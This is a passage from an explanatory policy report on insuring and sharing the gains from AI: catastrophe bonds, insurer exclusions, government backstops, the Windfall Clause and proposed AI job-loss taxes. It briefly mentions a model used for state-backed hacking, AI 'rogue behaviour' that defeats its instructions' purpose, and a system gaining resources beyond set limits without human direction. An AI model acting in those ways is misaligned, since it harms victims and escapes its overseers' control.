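The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon made up of a fixed part and a surcharge. The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less for the same cover. The index would combine results like those from METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for dangerous abilities.

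AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is five to seven times the expected loss, similar to the multiples investors charge for cyberattack bonds. According to figures from the rating agency AM Best, reported by Artemis, the insurer Chubb paid 5.4 times the expected loss on its latest cyberattack bond, down from 6.7 in 2024, while property catastrophe bonds averaged 2.97 in 2025.

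The estimate's weak point is the 2% yearly chance of a total loss, which is a guess. If investors put it at 5%, the same $50 million would buy only about $140 million to $200 million of cover. At 0.1%, it would buy $7 billion to $10 billion.

Even a $500 million bond could cover only a small part of the losses from a serious disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, puts the deaths and property damage of 11 September 2001 at $56 billion in today's money, and the total with lost output at about $150 billion. The bond would have covered less than 1% of the direct loss. Insuring $100 billion of damage at 10–14% would cost developers $10 billion to $14 billion a year, and investors would have to set aside more than the $61.3 billion they held in all catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers hopes that the market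 for AI catastrophe bonds could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would cover at most 5% of a $100 billion loss.

A rich developer has little need for $100 million of cover. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing and could pay a claim of that size itself. The bond matters more to victims, because the collateral would remain available if the developer went bankrupt or refused to pay. This gives regulators a reason to require the bonds, as AI Frontiers suggests they could, the way they require nuclear plants to carry liability cover.

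The incentive to be safe would also be small. If the safest developer paid 10% and the most careless paid 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in that much in a little over an hour. The surcharge would influence decisions about when to release a model only if the cover were many times larger.

An AI disaster would probably also push down AI shares, so AI Frontiers suggests that investors in the bonds could also bet against technology shares. That bet would lose money whenever the shares rose, so investors would want a higher coupon to compensate. AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, it would show that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But bonds can fail to sell for other reasons, as the 2004 longevity bond did. Trout and colleagues point out that developers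 know far more than investors about their own models, so somebody would have to assess the risk before investors could price it.

### An attack on a power grid as a test of the triggers

The proposal leaves the choice of trigger open. In a hypothetical case, criminals use a developer's model to break into a power grid's control systems. Five million homes lose electricity for four days, and the damage comes to $20 billion.

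| Trigger | What would release the money | When it would arrive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | A judgment that the developer owes damages | Years later | A court may blame only the criminals |
| Measured behaviour of the AI | Proof that a system gained access to resources beyond a set limit without human direction | Weeks or months later | People directed this attack, and the developer holds the logs |
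| Measured outage | Grid operators' count of homes without power | Days later | The bond would also pay for storms |
| Industry loss | AI-caused losses across all companies above a set total | Months or years later | Somebody must decide which losses AI caused |

AI Frontiers uses the second trigger as its example of a measurable event, but that trigger may fail in the kind of attack that seems most likely. Trout and colleagues describe a campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude for espionage against dozens of targets, with the model doing 80–90% of the tactical work. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, investors could argue that the remaining 10–20% meant people were in charge, and the developer could argue that they were not.

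An industry-loss trigger would avoid disputes over which company's model was responsible. But careful and careless developers would both receive money after the same disaster, which weakens the incentive to be careful. AI Frontiers relies on the safety surcharge to restore that incentive.

Its preferred starting point is a mixture in which a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether the developer was liable. In the grid attack, households would still wait years to be paid, but investors could not take back their principal when the bond matured. The escrow would work like the letter of credit that Argentina had to provide before it could appeal.

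Bonds that cover cyberattacks may already provide some protection, since an attack run by AI could cause the same insured losses as any other. In Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026), the investment manager Man Group argues that existing cyber bonds should withstand the release of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. These bonds pay only when a single attack causes losses above a high threshold, so insurers would have to cover the losses from a thousand smaller attacks themselves.

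The risk of deliberate attacks has been hard to sell to bond investors. According to Artemis, the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States appeared only in 2026, almost 25 years after the September 11 attacks. It provides the insurer AXA XL with $67.5 million of cover, shared between terrorism and named storms, including hurricanes.

### Bonds for the faults of today's systems

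A related design, the AI risk bond, is meant for systems already in use and sets aside whether future AI could threaten humanity. It would cover "rogue behaviour", such as a system that follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, or one that keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. The developer would define the event that triggers payment, independent auditors would rate the developer's safeguards, and the collateral would go to the victims.

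The design comes with a formula for the return investors would demand. They can earn a safe return r, or buy the bond and receive R unless the trigger event wipes out their money. Both figures include the original dollar, so a safe interest rate of 4% means that r is 1.04. If p is the chance of a payout and a measures how much investors dislike risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

R = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (e^(−ar) − p)]

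| Chance of a payout | Yield when a = 1 | Yield when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 27.0% |

When a = 4, no yield would attract investors to a bond with a 2% chance of a payout, because the denominator becomes negative. This is partly an artefact of the model's assumption that each investor puts everything into either the bond or the safe asset. A real fund would hold the bond as a small part of its portfolio.

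The chance of a payout depends in turn on what investors believe about the system:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Here μ is the system's average impact, τ is the level of harm that triggers the bond, and s measures how widely investors think the impact could vary. A developer can lower its yield by making the system safer, which raises μ, or by disclosing enough to reduce s. If a is 1, p starts at 2% and disclosure halves s, then p falls to 0.04% and the yield drops from 7.8% to 4.1%. The drop is this large because the model uses a bell-shaped curve, which makes extreme outcomes very rare. Disclosure can also reveal bad news, which would lower μ and raise the yield.

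Investors would demand a higher yield from a developer whose trigger is vague, as the designers expect. The designers expect the same for a trigger that is too narrow, but the formula implies the opposite. Setting the trigger τ at a more severe disaster makes a payout less likely, so investors accept a lower yield. A developer that wanted cheap finance would therefore choose a trigger that almost never led to a payout, and bondholders would accept it. Victims have no part in the negotiation, so a regulator would have to set the minimum cover for them.

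The bonds also seem a poor match for many of today's AI harms. A Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 to a man whom its Gemini model had wrongly linked to a betting site. Ordinary liability insurance handles claims of that size well, if insurers are willing to sell it.

### What insurers now exclude

Many businesses have had some unintended insurance against AI errors, because their general liability and cyber policies do not mention AI and a claim might succeed. Insurers call this silent cover and have started to remove it.

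Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers treat different threats differently. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against models whose accuracy declines over time, and other insurers advertise cover for false answers or deepfake fraud. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has published clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay.

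Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers have not checked their policies for them. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) reports that American states have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI.

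Insurers mainly fear having to cover many claims at once. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty update could affect thousands of insured firms at the same time.

AI developers can buy only limited insurance. Semafor reports that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though the figure is disputed. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic has also promised some customers unlimited indemnities. If one failure harmed many of those customers at once, they would all seek payment from a company whose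 own insurance had run out.

### Government as the last insurer

Trout and colleagues take the American nuclear industry as a model for handling the largest losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, reactor operators jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for anything beyond that. Under the same limits for AI, insurers would pay $500 million for the $20 billion grid attack, developers $13 billion and the government $6.5 billion. If five developers split their layer equally, each would pay $2.6 billion, far more than any surcharge in the proposed bonds, and so would have a reason to monitor the others.

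Allen proposes a similar plan, as does Stetler (2025) in *Reinsuring AI*. Both would require developers to buy private insurance, pool smaller losses across the industry and leave extreme losses to federal reinsurance. Trout and colleagues see room for catastrophe bonds within such a scheme, but the bonds are expensive because they are fully collateralized, and they supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

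The existing federal terrorism risk programme would not be enough. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told the US Treasury that most cyber incidents probably cannot count as terrorism and asked for a separate federal cyber reinsurance programme. In the grid attack, the victims would have no terrorism cover if the attackers were criminals seeking a ransom, but might have it if a militant group did the same damage.

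*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters that no insurer could. In exchange, every developer that trained a model above a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the chance of a disaster, which officials would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers' own.

Developers would want to report a low risk, so the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If experts expect 20% of their colleagues to choose "above 1% a year" and 30% do, everyone who chose it earns a bonus. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high will tend to expect that answer to be more common than others predict, and so to expect a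 bonus for giving it. Officials would ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research that all developers can use. The government would add more to projects with many backers, using a formula that sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

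No government could pay compensation after human extinction, as Trout acknowledges. For that risk, the fee would work as a tax on dangerous training and would be useful only if it made developers more careful. That depends on how well experts can estimate very small probabilities that nobody can check. Bond investors would face the same difficulty.

Insurance can also create moral hazard among developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers sometimes more than make up for this by inspecting their customers, sharing good practice and refusing the worst risks. For AI, the paper recommends one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers together, and a law that requires cover for catastrophes only. The law would not let a developer meet this requirement through an insurer it owned alone, since the developer would still bear the loss. Bond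 investors are less likely to reduce risk in these ways, because most hold small stakes in many bonds and have no inspectors.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, deals with extreme success rather than the disasters that catastrophe bonds and public backstops cover. A company would promise to give away a rising share of any profits above a huge threshold, and would do so while such profits still looked very unlikely. OpenAI's profit cap had a similar purpose, but it limited only the returns of OpenAI's investors, while any AI company could sign the clause.

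The profit thresholds are shares of world output. In an illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. If world output is $120 trillion, the company starts to owe money when its yearly profits pass $120 billion, a level that only a handful of companies have ever reached. A company with profits of $2 trillion would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $800 billion, or about $171 billion, which is 8.5% of its profits.

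Promising this costs a company little today. If it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a year, its expected cost is $171 million, and in return it can gain goodwill from the public and from governments that might otherwise tax it more heavily. The same reasoning led governments to issue GDP warrants with little thought about what they might owe. For this clause, the low expected cost is useful because companies must sign before they know who will win.

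Using profit as the measure has its own weaknesses. A company that spends all its revenue on new data centres may report no profit, however powerful it becomes. The profits of an AI boom might also go to companies that never signed, such as chip makers or businesses that use AI. Tying the threshold to world output at least keeps it in proportion if the whole economy grows quickly.

### When companies would sign

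In 2021, Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack published a game-theoretic model of the clause in which companies race to build transformative AI and are tempted to cut corners on safety. They found that companies in the model gain from joining the clause in a wide range of cases, join more often when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave after learning how strong their rivals are.

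A simplified game shows how a promise to give money away could make a race safer. Two equally strong companies compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that rushes against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. A rushed system causes a disaster 30% of the time, and then neither company gets anything. Under a profit-sharing clause, the winner gives 40 to good causes, and each company values a donated dollar half as much as a dollar of its own. The outcome is then worth 80 to the winner and 20 to the loser.

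| | Both careful | Rushing against a careful rival | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 50 | 56 | 35 |
| With the clause | 50 | 47.6 | 35 |

Without the clause, each company does better by rushing no matter what its rival does, so both rush and each ends up with 35. With the clause, a company no longer gains by rushing against a careful rival, because losing is less bad and a disaster would destroy the donation too. Both can then settle on being careful. They could still both rush if neither trusted the other, since a careful company would get only 22.4 against a rival that rushes.

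In this game, the clause changes behaviour only when the chance of a disaster from rushing is between about 26% and 38%. Companies rush anyway when the risk is lower, and they are careful without a clause when it is higher. The clause has no effect on companies that don't care about the good causes, because it shrinks all their payoffs in the same proportion. Leaders who want to win for the sake of winning would be as hard to influence here as in a race between two powers.

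### What a court would order

A company might sign a profit-sharing clause and then refuse to pay. Courts in common-law countries usually award damages for breach of contract, based on the suing party's own loss. If two AI companies promised each other to share profits with a charity and one kept the money, the other would have lost very little and might win very little. Courts can order a company to keep its promise, but they treat such orders as the exception.

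Careful drafting can answer much of this objection. A foundation representing the beneficiaries could sign the contract and be owed the exact sum the formula produces. If the company refused to pay, the foundation could sue for the debt, and the court would not have to estimate a loss. The parties can agree in advance that a court may enforce the promise, as Amazon and OpenAI did. They can send disputes to arbitration, because courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' awards, and they can bind subsidiaries so that the company cannot avoid the clause by moving its profits to one that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that directors may lawfully sign such a clause, although shareholders could still sue over it.

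No contract can make a company pay if the company has become powerful enough to ignore the courts. Holders of Argentina's GDP-linked warrants won their case against a much weaker debtor and are still looking for assets to seize. If a company handed over shares at the start, its beneficiaries would depend less on collecting payments later.

### What companies have pledged

According to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, before its listing, subject to stockholders' approval. The stake would be worth almost $50 billion at the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion earlier that year. The fund is an entity within Anthropic and might support charities or pay money to "specific populations", but the company has given few details of whom it would help.

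OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, which invest on the public's behalf (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Elon Musk has promised one SpaceX share to every child in America (The National, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*).

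A fixed stake and a Windfall Clause would share profits very differently across possible futures. The table uses the schedule above, keeps world output at $120 trillion and treats a 5% stake as a claim on 5% of yearly profits.

| Yearly profits | Owed under the clause | 5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $25 billion |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | $100 billion |
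| $10 trillion | $1.77 trillion | $500 billion |

The stake is worth more than the clause until profits reach about $1.5 trillion a year, but the clause is worth much more in the extreme boom it was designed for. A company could combine them by giving shares now and a warrant for more shares if its value multiplied, which is roughly what the OpenAI Foundation holds.

Nobody has yet sold an AI catastrophe bond. Leung and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a measurable trigger that both sides would accept. No AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause either, and the companies that have pledged shares have not published a formula for who will receive the money.

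## Proposals to tie taxes and payments to AI job loss

An AI company that pledges shares still decides whom it helps and when. Several American politicians have proposed laws that would set rules for both in advance, mostly based on the unemployment rate, and OpenAI has suggested something similar.

### What each proposal would do

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) in August 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would owe the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models processed and 3% of what customers paid for its AI services. A company with $1 billion in AI sales would owe $30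 million, unless its tokens were worth more than $1.5 billion, as they might be if it gave many of them away. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar says a company could otherwise avoid the tax by redefining the token.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and both rise by formula above that. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them.

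The money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits that hire people for work such as child care and building homes. The jobs would be full-time and come with health insurance comparable to what federal employees get. Casar prefers jobs to cash payments because he thinks most people want to work. He also thinks retraining alone would be useless against mass unemployment.

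Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment was above 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Agencies that make grants, lend money or write regulations would have to prioritize the effects on employment. The trigger would not release any payments. A separate bill would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, living stipends and public jobs.

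Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. It would pay Americans directly "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to a campaign memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. The money would come from a token tax, public stakes in leading AI companies and smaller tax breaks for investment that reduces work. Bores compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

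According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), OpenAI proposed in April 2026 that unemployment payments and wage insurance rise automatically when measures of AI displacement pass set thresholds, then phase out once conditions stabilise. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If it covered half the loss, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year.

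Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, from October 2026, has two kinds of trigger for aid. Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, whatever the cause (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). People who lost their jobs to technological change could also receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. Wyden has separately proposed a tax on data-centre operators to raise money for displaced workers.

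| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | U-4 above 5% raises the tax rate | Large AI companies | People hired into public jobs |
| Schatz's planned response | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Nobody directly | Nobody directly |
| Bores's AI Dividend | Job losses attributed to AI | AI companies and their customers | The public |
| OpenAI's idea | Measures of AI displacement above set thresholds | The government | People who lose jobs or take lower pay |
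| Wyden's bill, longer benefits | Unemployment at 8.5% | The government and employers | Anyone eligible for unemployment benefits |
| Wyden's bill, retraining pay | Job loss caused by technology | The government, perhaps through a data-centre tax | Displaced workers in training |

### How the triggers would have behaved in the past

Unemployment has been high enough to meet Schatz's condition at some point in every decade since the 1940s. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly averages since 1948, it has stayed above 5.5% for at least two quarters on about ten occasions, if brief dips below that rate are ignored. AI caused none of these periods, the longest of which ran from 1974 to 1988. Altogether, the rate has been above 5.5% for more than 40% of the time since 1948.

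Such false alarms would cost little under Schatz's plan, since agencies would only have to change their priorities. If the same rule also triggered payments, the plan would become a standing programme for ordinary recessions. That may be good policy, but it would cost far more than insurance against AI alone.

Waiting for two quarters also makes the response slow. Quarterly unemployment first exceeded 5.5% in the third quarter of 2008, so the rule would have taken effect at the end of that year. By then the recession had lasted a year and unemployment was above 7%.

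Another Senate bill, S. 2312, would add a relative trigger to the Extended Benefits programme. The trigger would switch on when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its recent low, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. A rule like this would have switched on in 2024 without a recession. The table applies all three thresholds to the national rate.

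| Threshold | When it would have been met since 1948 | A job loss it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5.5% for two quarters | About ten times | A rise from 4% that stops at 5.4% |
| 8.5% | Four times, in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, 2009–11 and 2020 | Anything milder than the worst recessions |
| Half a point above the low of the past 12 months | In every recession, and in 2024 | A steady rise of less than half a point a year |

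If AI pushed unemployment from 4.0% to 5.4% over three years, it would put about 2.4 million more Americans out of work without meeting any of these conditions. Casar's tax rate would respond better, because it starts to rise at 5% and has no two-quarter waiting period.

### People who stop looking for work

All these triggers rely on people continuing to look for work. In a town of 1,000 adults, 595 have jobs and 25 are looking for one, so unemployment is 4.0%. AI then eliminates 30 of the jobs.

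| What the 30 people do | Official unemployment rate | U-4 | Adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job losses | 4.0% | 4.0% | 59.5% |
| All look for work | 8.9% | 8.9% | 56.5% |
| All have recently given up looking | 4.2% | 8.9% | 56.5% |
| All gave up more than a year ago | 4.2% | 4.2% | 56.5% |

In the third row, the loss would count toward Casar's threshold but not Schatz's or Wyden's. But the Bureau counts people as discouraged only if they have looked for work in the past 12 months, so in the last row U-4 is back near its old level. Casar's tax would return to its lowest rate even though nobody had found a job.

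The share of adults with a job falls by the same amount whether people who lose their jobs look for new ones or stop looking. Lawmakers could use the share for people aged 25 to 54, because an ageing population lowers the figure for all adults. This measure would still change for reasons other than AI, such as a rise in the cost of child care. Benefit claims would be a worse measure. They have not risen along with the unemployment rate in 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

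Employment figures would also miss workers who keep their jobs at lower pay. According to Senator Jim Banks (2026), experts at a July 2026 Senate hearing expected AI to change the tasks people do at work more than to cause mass unemployment. OpenAI's wage insurance is the only payment among these proposals aimed directly at lower pay, and its threshold would need to reflect wages as well as employment.

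### Whether AI has to be the cause

The Bores and OpenAI proposals would pay only for job losses caused by AI, so someone would have to measure those losses. Blockchain News cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 16,000 lost jobs a month, and Morgan Stanley research that described the effect as "modest so far". Goldman's figure equals 192,000 jobs a year, or about 0.1% of the labour force, and the unemployment rate often moves that much in a month for no clear reason. Employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so Goldman's estimate is about 1% of those job losses.

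Several bills would improve data on AI's effect on jobs. One from Senators Hawley and Warner would require certain companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects their hiring and layoffs (Axios, *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, 2025). Another, from Banks and three other senators, would track layoffs in which AI was "a substantial factor" (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

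Companies' reports would be informative if no money depended on them, but if it did, some employers would have a reason to misstate why they cut jobs. A company that feared a tax or bad publicity would blame weak sales, while one that wanted to impress investors, or to help its departing staff qualify for aid, would blame AI. Often there would be no single correct cause to report. For example, a call centre might close after its software took over a third of the calls, a competitor took a tenth of its customers and its lease expired.

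The United States has tied aid to the cause of a layoff before. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials had to investigate whether foreign trade had contributed importantly to a layoff before the workers could receive help. AI's role in a layoff is harder to establish, because imports pass through customs but nobody outside a company sees which tasks its software has taken over.

Offering help regardless of why someone lost a job avoids having to investigate whether AI was the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for supporting people who lose a job "for any reason". Wyden's bill applies this principle to its longer benefits but not to its retraining pay, so two people laid off on the same day could receive different amounts of help because only one of their employers had mentioned software.

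The argument for ignoring the cause of unemployment is weaker when the trigger raises a tax. In a recession caused by a pandemic or a banking crisis, Casar's formula would charge AI companies more for unemployment they had not caused. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but this brings back the problems of a discretionary trigger, since companies would lobby for a suspension in every recession.

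Casar's bill also requires establishing a cause, but only when a company uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. The company would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A company that did not replace departing staff could claim that it had used the model to improve its service.

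### Whether the money would be there

Wage-based contributions fund American unemployment insurance, so its income shrinks as jobs disappear. Casar chose to tax AI rather than company profits because AI sales should grow with unemployment, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. As unemployment rose, revenue would increase through both a larger tax base and a higher rate.

The example below tests that argument. Each public job costs $60,000 a year, the labour force is 170 million, and the tax on sales rises from 3% to 6% when unemployment reaches 8%. The 6% rate and the sales figures are assumptions made for this example.

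| Outcome | AI sales | Unemployment | Revenue | Jobs funded | Extra people unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 billion | 4% | $6 billion | 100,000 | – |
| Boom with heavy job losses | $2 trillion | 10% | $120 billion | 2 million | 10.2 million |
| Recession unrelated to AI | $200 billion | 8% | $12 billion | 200,000 | 6.8 million |
| AI investment bust | $100 billion | 8% | $6 billion | 100,000 | 6.8 million |

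In the boom, revenue rises twentyfold, as Casar intends, but still pays for only a fifth of the jobs needed. Funding them all would require a tax rate of about 31%. In the bust, the higher rate only makes up for lost sales, so the programme gets no extra money even though 6.8 million more people are out of work.

Falling AI prices could weaken the link to job loss even in a boom. Both of Casar's calculations depend on the value of tokens, not on how much work they do. If competition cut the price of AI by 90% while its use grew fivefold, sales revenue would halve even as machines took over more jobs. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would become very large relative to the price.

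Wyden's data-centre tax would have the same weakness in a bust, when operators lose revenue and builders lose contracts. The public stakes in AI companies that Bores wants would also lose value. None of these sources would replace ordinary government borrowing in a slump that began with AI companies.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes collecting the tax immediately, reserving it by law for displaced workers, and choosing the form of help later, since nobody knows which industries will lose most. A 3% tax on $200 billion a year would raise $30 billion in five years. The fund should hold safe assets, not AI shares.

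The drawback is that workers would not be promised payments in advance. Congress would have to agree on payments during the crisis, and other programmes would compete for the money, as they do in Alaska. Casar's tax rate would change without a vote, but grants from the fund would face the same risks if Congress had to approve the spending each year.

### Objections and replies

The Cato Institute (2026), which favours low taxes, argues that the tax would raise too little to matter because its base is too small and companies would reduce or move their AI spending to avoid it. It cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027. A 3% tax on all of that, which is much more than Casar's bill would tax, would raise $42 billion. At $60,000 a job, this would employ 700,000 people, or about 0.4% of the labour force. The objection is correct about today's economy, but the bill's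 rate and base would both be larger in the boom its sponsors fear.

One objection to taxing AI is that it would delay gains that could raise wages. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a tax specifically on AI to slow adoption without raising enough to fix the national debt. Rep. Greg Casar wants an AI tax to slow job loss as well as pay for jobs, but the more it slows job loss, the less money it can provide for jobs.

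Supporters reply that the tax system already favours machines. OnLabor points out that businesses can deduct the cost of AI but pay payroll tax on employees. Businesses can also deduct wages, so the difference is the payroll tax. An employer who replaces an employee paid $60,000 with a $10,000 AI service saves about $4,600 in payroll tax and would owe $300 on the service at Casar's 3%. But the employer saves $50,000 in wages after paying for the service, so neither tax would change the decision.

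A tax would change an employer's choice between AI and a person only where AI was slightly cheaper. If the AI service cost $50,000, a 30% tax would raise its price to $65,000, compared with about $64,600 for the employee. The harm that opponents fear and the job protection that supporters hope for would therefore both be small at the starting rates, but considerable at rates high enough to fund mass employment.

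The risk of investment moving abroad is a stronger objection to Wyden's plan than to Casar's. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, another critic, warned that ending tax breaks for US data centres could drive investment overseas. *Token Taxes*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference, proposes charging the tax at the point of sale instead and enforcing it through government systems for monitoring computing power. An American customer would then owe the same tax wherever the data centre was. Companies could still avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

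Enforcement also requires a workable definition of what is being taxed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and has the same doubt about identifying a single token. Casar's second measure, sales revenue, avoids part of this problem, though a software company that includes AI in a subscription would have to decide how much of the price was for AI.

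Critics on both left and right suggest taxing income from capital more broadly. Patel and Gordon would do so because AI's gains are likely to go to owners of capital, who already pay lower rates than workers. ITEP, a tax research group, recommends ending tax breaks on capital gains and would do so even without AI. The Tax Foundation prefers taxing profits. A broad tax would reach gains at chip makers and businesses that use AI, which a tax on model developers would miss. Its revenue would depend less on AI sales and so hold up better in an AI bust, although profits and capital gains also fall in most slumps.

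The last dispute is over whether to act before the job losses appear. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could waste resources and underpreparing could leave workers without support. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, argues that the tax will raise little if the industry's predictions are wrong and will be needed if they are right. That is a good argument for the part of the rate that rises with unemployment, but the 2% and 3% rates would apply even if no one ever lost a job to AI. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, although it would cost his company money.

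### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. The House referred Casar's bill to two committees on 6 August, the day he introduced it, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PolicyRisk lists four sponsors for the bill, all Democrats, and no votes on it. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, supports Wyden's bill, but Blake reports that it is unlikely to get through a committee that Republicans control. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September that would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers (Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026)). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

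Schatz's trigger was still a plan when Axios described it in February, and Bores's dividend was a campaign proposal. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund, but it had not published thresholds for the benefits.

With unemployment at 4.0%, the thresholds in Casar's, Schatz's and Wyden's proposals are not close to being met. Bores thinks it will be too late to pass such a law once jobs have gone and wealth is concentrated, and Forethought gives the same reason for signing agreements early. But low unemployment makes the laws harder to pass, because the companies that would pay can already estimate the cost, while most of the workers who would benefit do not yet know that they would.
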